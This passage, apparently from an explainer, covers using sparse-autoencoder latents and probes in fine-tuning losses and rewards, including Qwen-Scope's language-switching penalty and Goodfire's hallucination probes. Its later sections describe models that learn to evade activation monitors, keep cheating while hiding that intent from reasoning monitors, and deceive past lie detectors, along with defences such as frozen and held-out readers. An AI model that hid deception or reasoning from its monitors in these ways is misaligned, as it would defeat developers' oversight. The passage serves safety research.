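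A developer could use a latent like this to spot a problem with a dataset before the damage shows up in ordinary tests. In the same study, a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour, a fix that doesn't depend on reading activations.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a more targeted method, which estimates how much each latent contributes to a bad answer compared with a good one. This helps because a latent can become more active during fine-tuning without being responsible for a particular bad answer. For example, suppose one latent has a value of 5 and raises the log-probability of the bad answer by 0.1 per unit, while another has a value of 1 and raises it by 2 per unit. Their estimated contributions are 0.5 and 2, so the second latent matters more despite its lower value. The method also works without an earlier version of the model for comparison.

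Both studies are examples of research uptake. OpenAI deliberately trained the misaligned GPT-4o models for its experiments, and the published work doesn't identify a released model that OpenAI repaired with either method.

### Adding a latent to the loss

*Qwen-Scope* also uses latents in the loss itself, to fix the same kind of language switching that Anthropic found in Claude. The team identified latents that were much more active in one language than in others. The value of the latent for Chinese rose over the tokens before a model switched to Chinese. Removing that latent's direction just before the switch reduced switching, while removing the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

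The team then added a penalty to the usual fine-tuning loss:

loss = usual loss + *λ* Σ max(0, *a*ₛ − *α*)

Here *a*ₛ is the value of latent *s* before the SAE's cutoff, and *α* is its average value on text in the language of the example. If the latent for Chinese averages −3 on English text and has a value of −1 on one English token, it adds 2 to the sum. A baseline of zero would not penalise this value, even though it is higher than usual. The penalty does not apply to examples meant to be in Chinese.

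The following table shows the share of responses with unwanted text in each language, after training on 210,000 examples:

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With added reinforcement learning | With the latent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
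| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The penalty worked very well on the smaller model, but for Chinese on the larger one it was barely better than reinforcement learning. In a second set of runs with 110,000 examples, reinforcement learning did slightly better for Russian on the 8-billion-parameter model, with a rate of 0.06% compared with 0.07%, although the team writes that its method consistently beat the alternatives. Some of the percentage reductions printed for reinforcement learning on that model don't match the rates beside them, so the rates are the safer figures to use.

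On the 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty had the side effects of lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 52.2% to 50.1% and raising a coding score from 95.9% to 98.3%.

The team decided against applying the same penalty to endless repetition because the latents involved were also active when the model repeated something for a good reason, such as when a user asked it to copy out the question. Training the model to suppress these latents could have damaged its ability to repeat text when appropriate.

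All of these were experimental runs. Alibaba could use the methods on its products, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't name any released Qwen model trained with them.

### Goodfire's features as rewards

Some goals are hard to turn into a reward because checking each answer takes too long. A long answer about a historical figure may contain dozens of facts, and a person or another model has to look up each one. Goodfire tried replacing these checks with the answering model's internal signs of uncertainty.

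In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad and colleagues trained probes to detect claims that Gemma 3 12B had probably made up. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to correct its doubtful claims, with the probes' scores determining the reward. Despite the word "features" in the title, the method used no SAE, so the result is not evidence for SAEs.

The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original when the probes also ran alongside it and helped it find claims to correct, so training alone doesn't account for the whole improvement. Its scores on standard benchmarks held up. The experiment used an open research model, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method.

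### Why training against a reading may ruin it

Many safety researchers object to putting internal readings into the loss or the reward. They worry that the model will learn to avoid the reading while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect. The model would then still misbehave, and the developer's tool for noticing it would no longer work.

Suppose, for example, that a model's activation has two entries, and the model deceives the user whenever they sum to 1. A probe reads only the first entry. Before training, a deceptive answer has the activation (1, 0), and the probe detects it. Penalising the probe's score could change the activation to (0, 0), which stops the deception. It could also change it to (0, 1), in which case the model still deceives the user but the probe reads zero. The penalty is equally low in both cases, so if deception earns a higher reward on the task, training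 favours (0, 1).

Real models seem able to comply with harmful requests without triggering monitors on their activations. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model do this. Against some probes, they cut detection from 100% to zero while about 90% of the attacks still worked. They optimised the attacks directly against the probes, which is a harsher test than most training.

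OpenAI found a similar problem with written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing down its intention.

A model should learn to hide from a reading especially easily when the reading is part of the loss, as in Qwen's language penalty, because training can then calculate exactly which changes to the activations would lower the reading. Qwen's result is still trustworthy because the team measured success by looking for foreign text in the answers, not by checking whether the latents had stopped activating. A developer who penalised a latent that represents deception would have no equally simple way to check the result.

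A reward guides training less directly, because it only makes whole answers more or less likely. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding tasks and penalised them for triggering a deception probe. Some models became honest, while others learned to justify their cheating in ways that didn't trigger the probe. The models' activations also drifted away from what the probe could recognise, with or without the penalty. A strong penalty combined with a limit on how far the model moved from its starting point could produce honest models.

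### Ways to protect the reader

One defence is to take the reading from a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy processes the same text, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Goodfire used this design. In the small example, the model in training could no longer avoid detection by moving its deception from the first entry to the second, because the probe would not be reading its activations.

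The model could still learn to write false claims in a style that readings from the frozen copy fail to flag. This is the ordinary problem of a model exploiting a flawed reward, and developers can look for it by checking answers against outside sources. The lower hallucination rate in Goodfire's experiment suggests that exploitation didn't cancel out the benefit, although longer training might expose more weaknesses in the reward.

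Another defence is to keep some readers out of training and use them only for tests. This works if the held-out readers depend on different information from those used in training. In the small example, a second probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) scores the original deceptive activation at 0.6 and the hidden one at 0.8, so it still detects the deception. With weights (0.95, 0.31), the score would drop from 0.95 to 0.31, and the probe might miss it. Two probes trained on the same examples are likely to be similar, so the second may add little protection.

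Anthropic treats Claude's written reasoning as a kind of held-out reading. It tried to keep rewards from directly influencing the reasoning of Opus 4.6, but a technical error allowed this in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. To look for hidden codes, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another on paraphrases. The two did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the exact wording probably carried little hidden information. The test covered only mathematics and wasn't designed to show what would have happened if rewards had influenced the reasoning more.

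Held-out readers also have to keep working as the model changes. Anthropic's SAE for Opus 4.6 was trained on one snapshot and transferred well to others, and a text-producing reader trained on an early snapshot remained useful later. But the drift that Taufeeque and colleagues found shows that developers can't assume a reader will keep working, even if they never train against it.

The most cautious option is to use readings only to choose or repair data. In the language-switching case, a person could see that a Russian answer to an English prompt was wrong, regardless of the NLA's output. Swift and Psounis took readings from one model and trained others. In both cases, the trained model received no reward for changing its activations.

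Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, offer some evidence that the training method affects whether a model becomes honest or learns to evade a lie detector. They used a detector based on activations to help label which of two answers was better. A model rewarded for new answers it wrote during training could learn to evade the detector and deceive people more than 85% of the time. A model trained on a fixed set of labelled answers deceived people less than 25% of the time when the detector was realistically accurate. But the reward-based method produced honest models if the detector was accurate enough or the model had to stay close enough to its starting point.

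Choosing data doesn't remove the risk. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model on different data and releases the one with the cleanest reading, the released model may be the one that the tool reads least accurately. But choosing one model out of 20 provides at most about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20). Training with a reward can use a separate score for each of millions of answers, which gives it far more opportunity to produce a model that the tool misreads.
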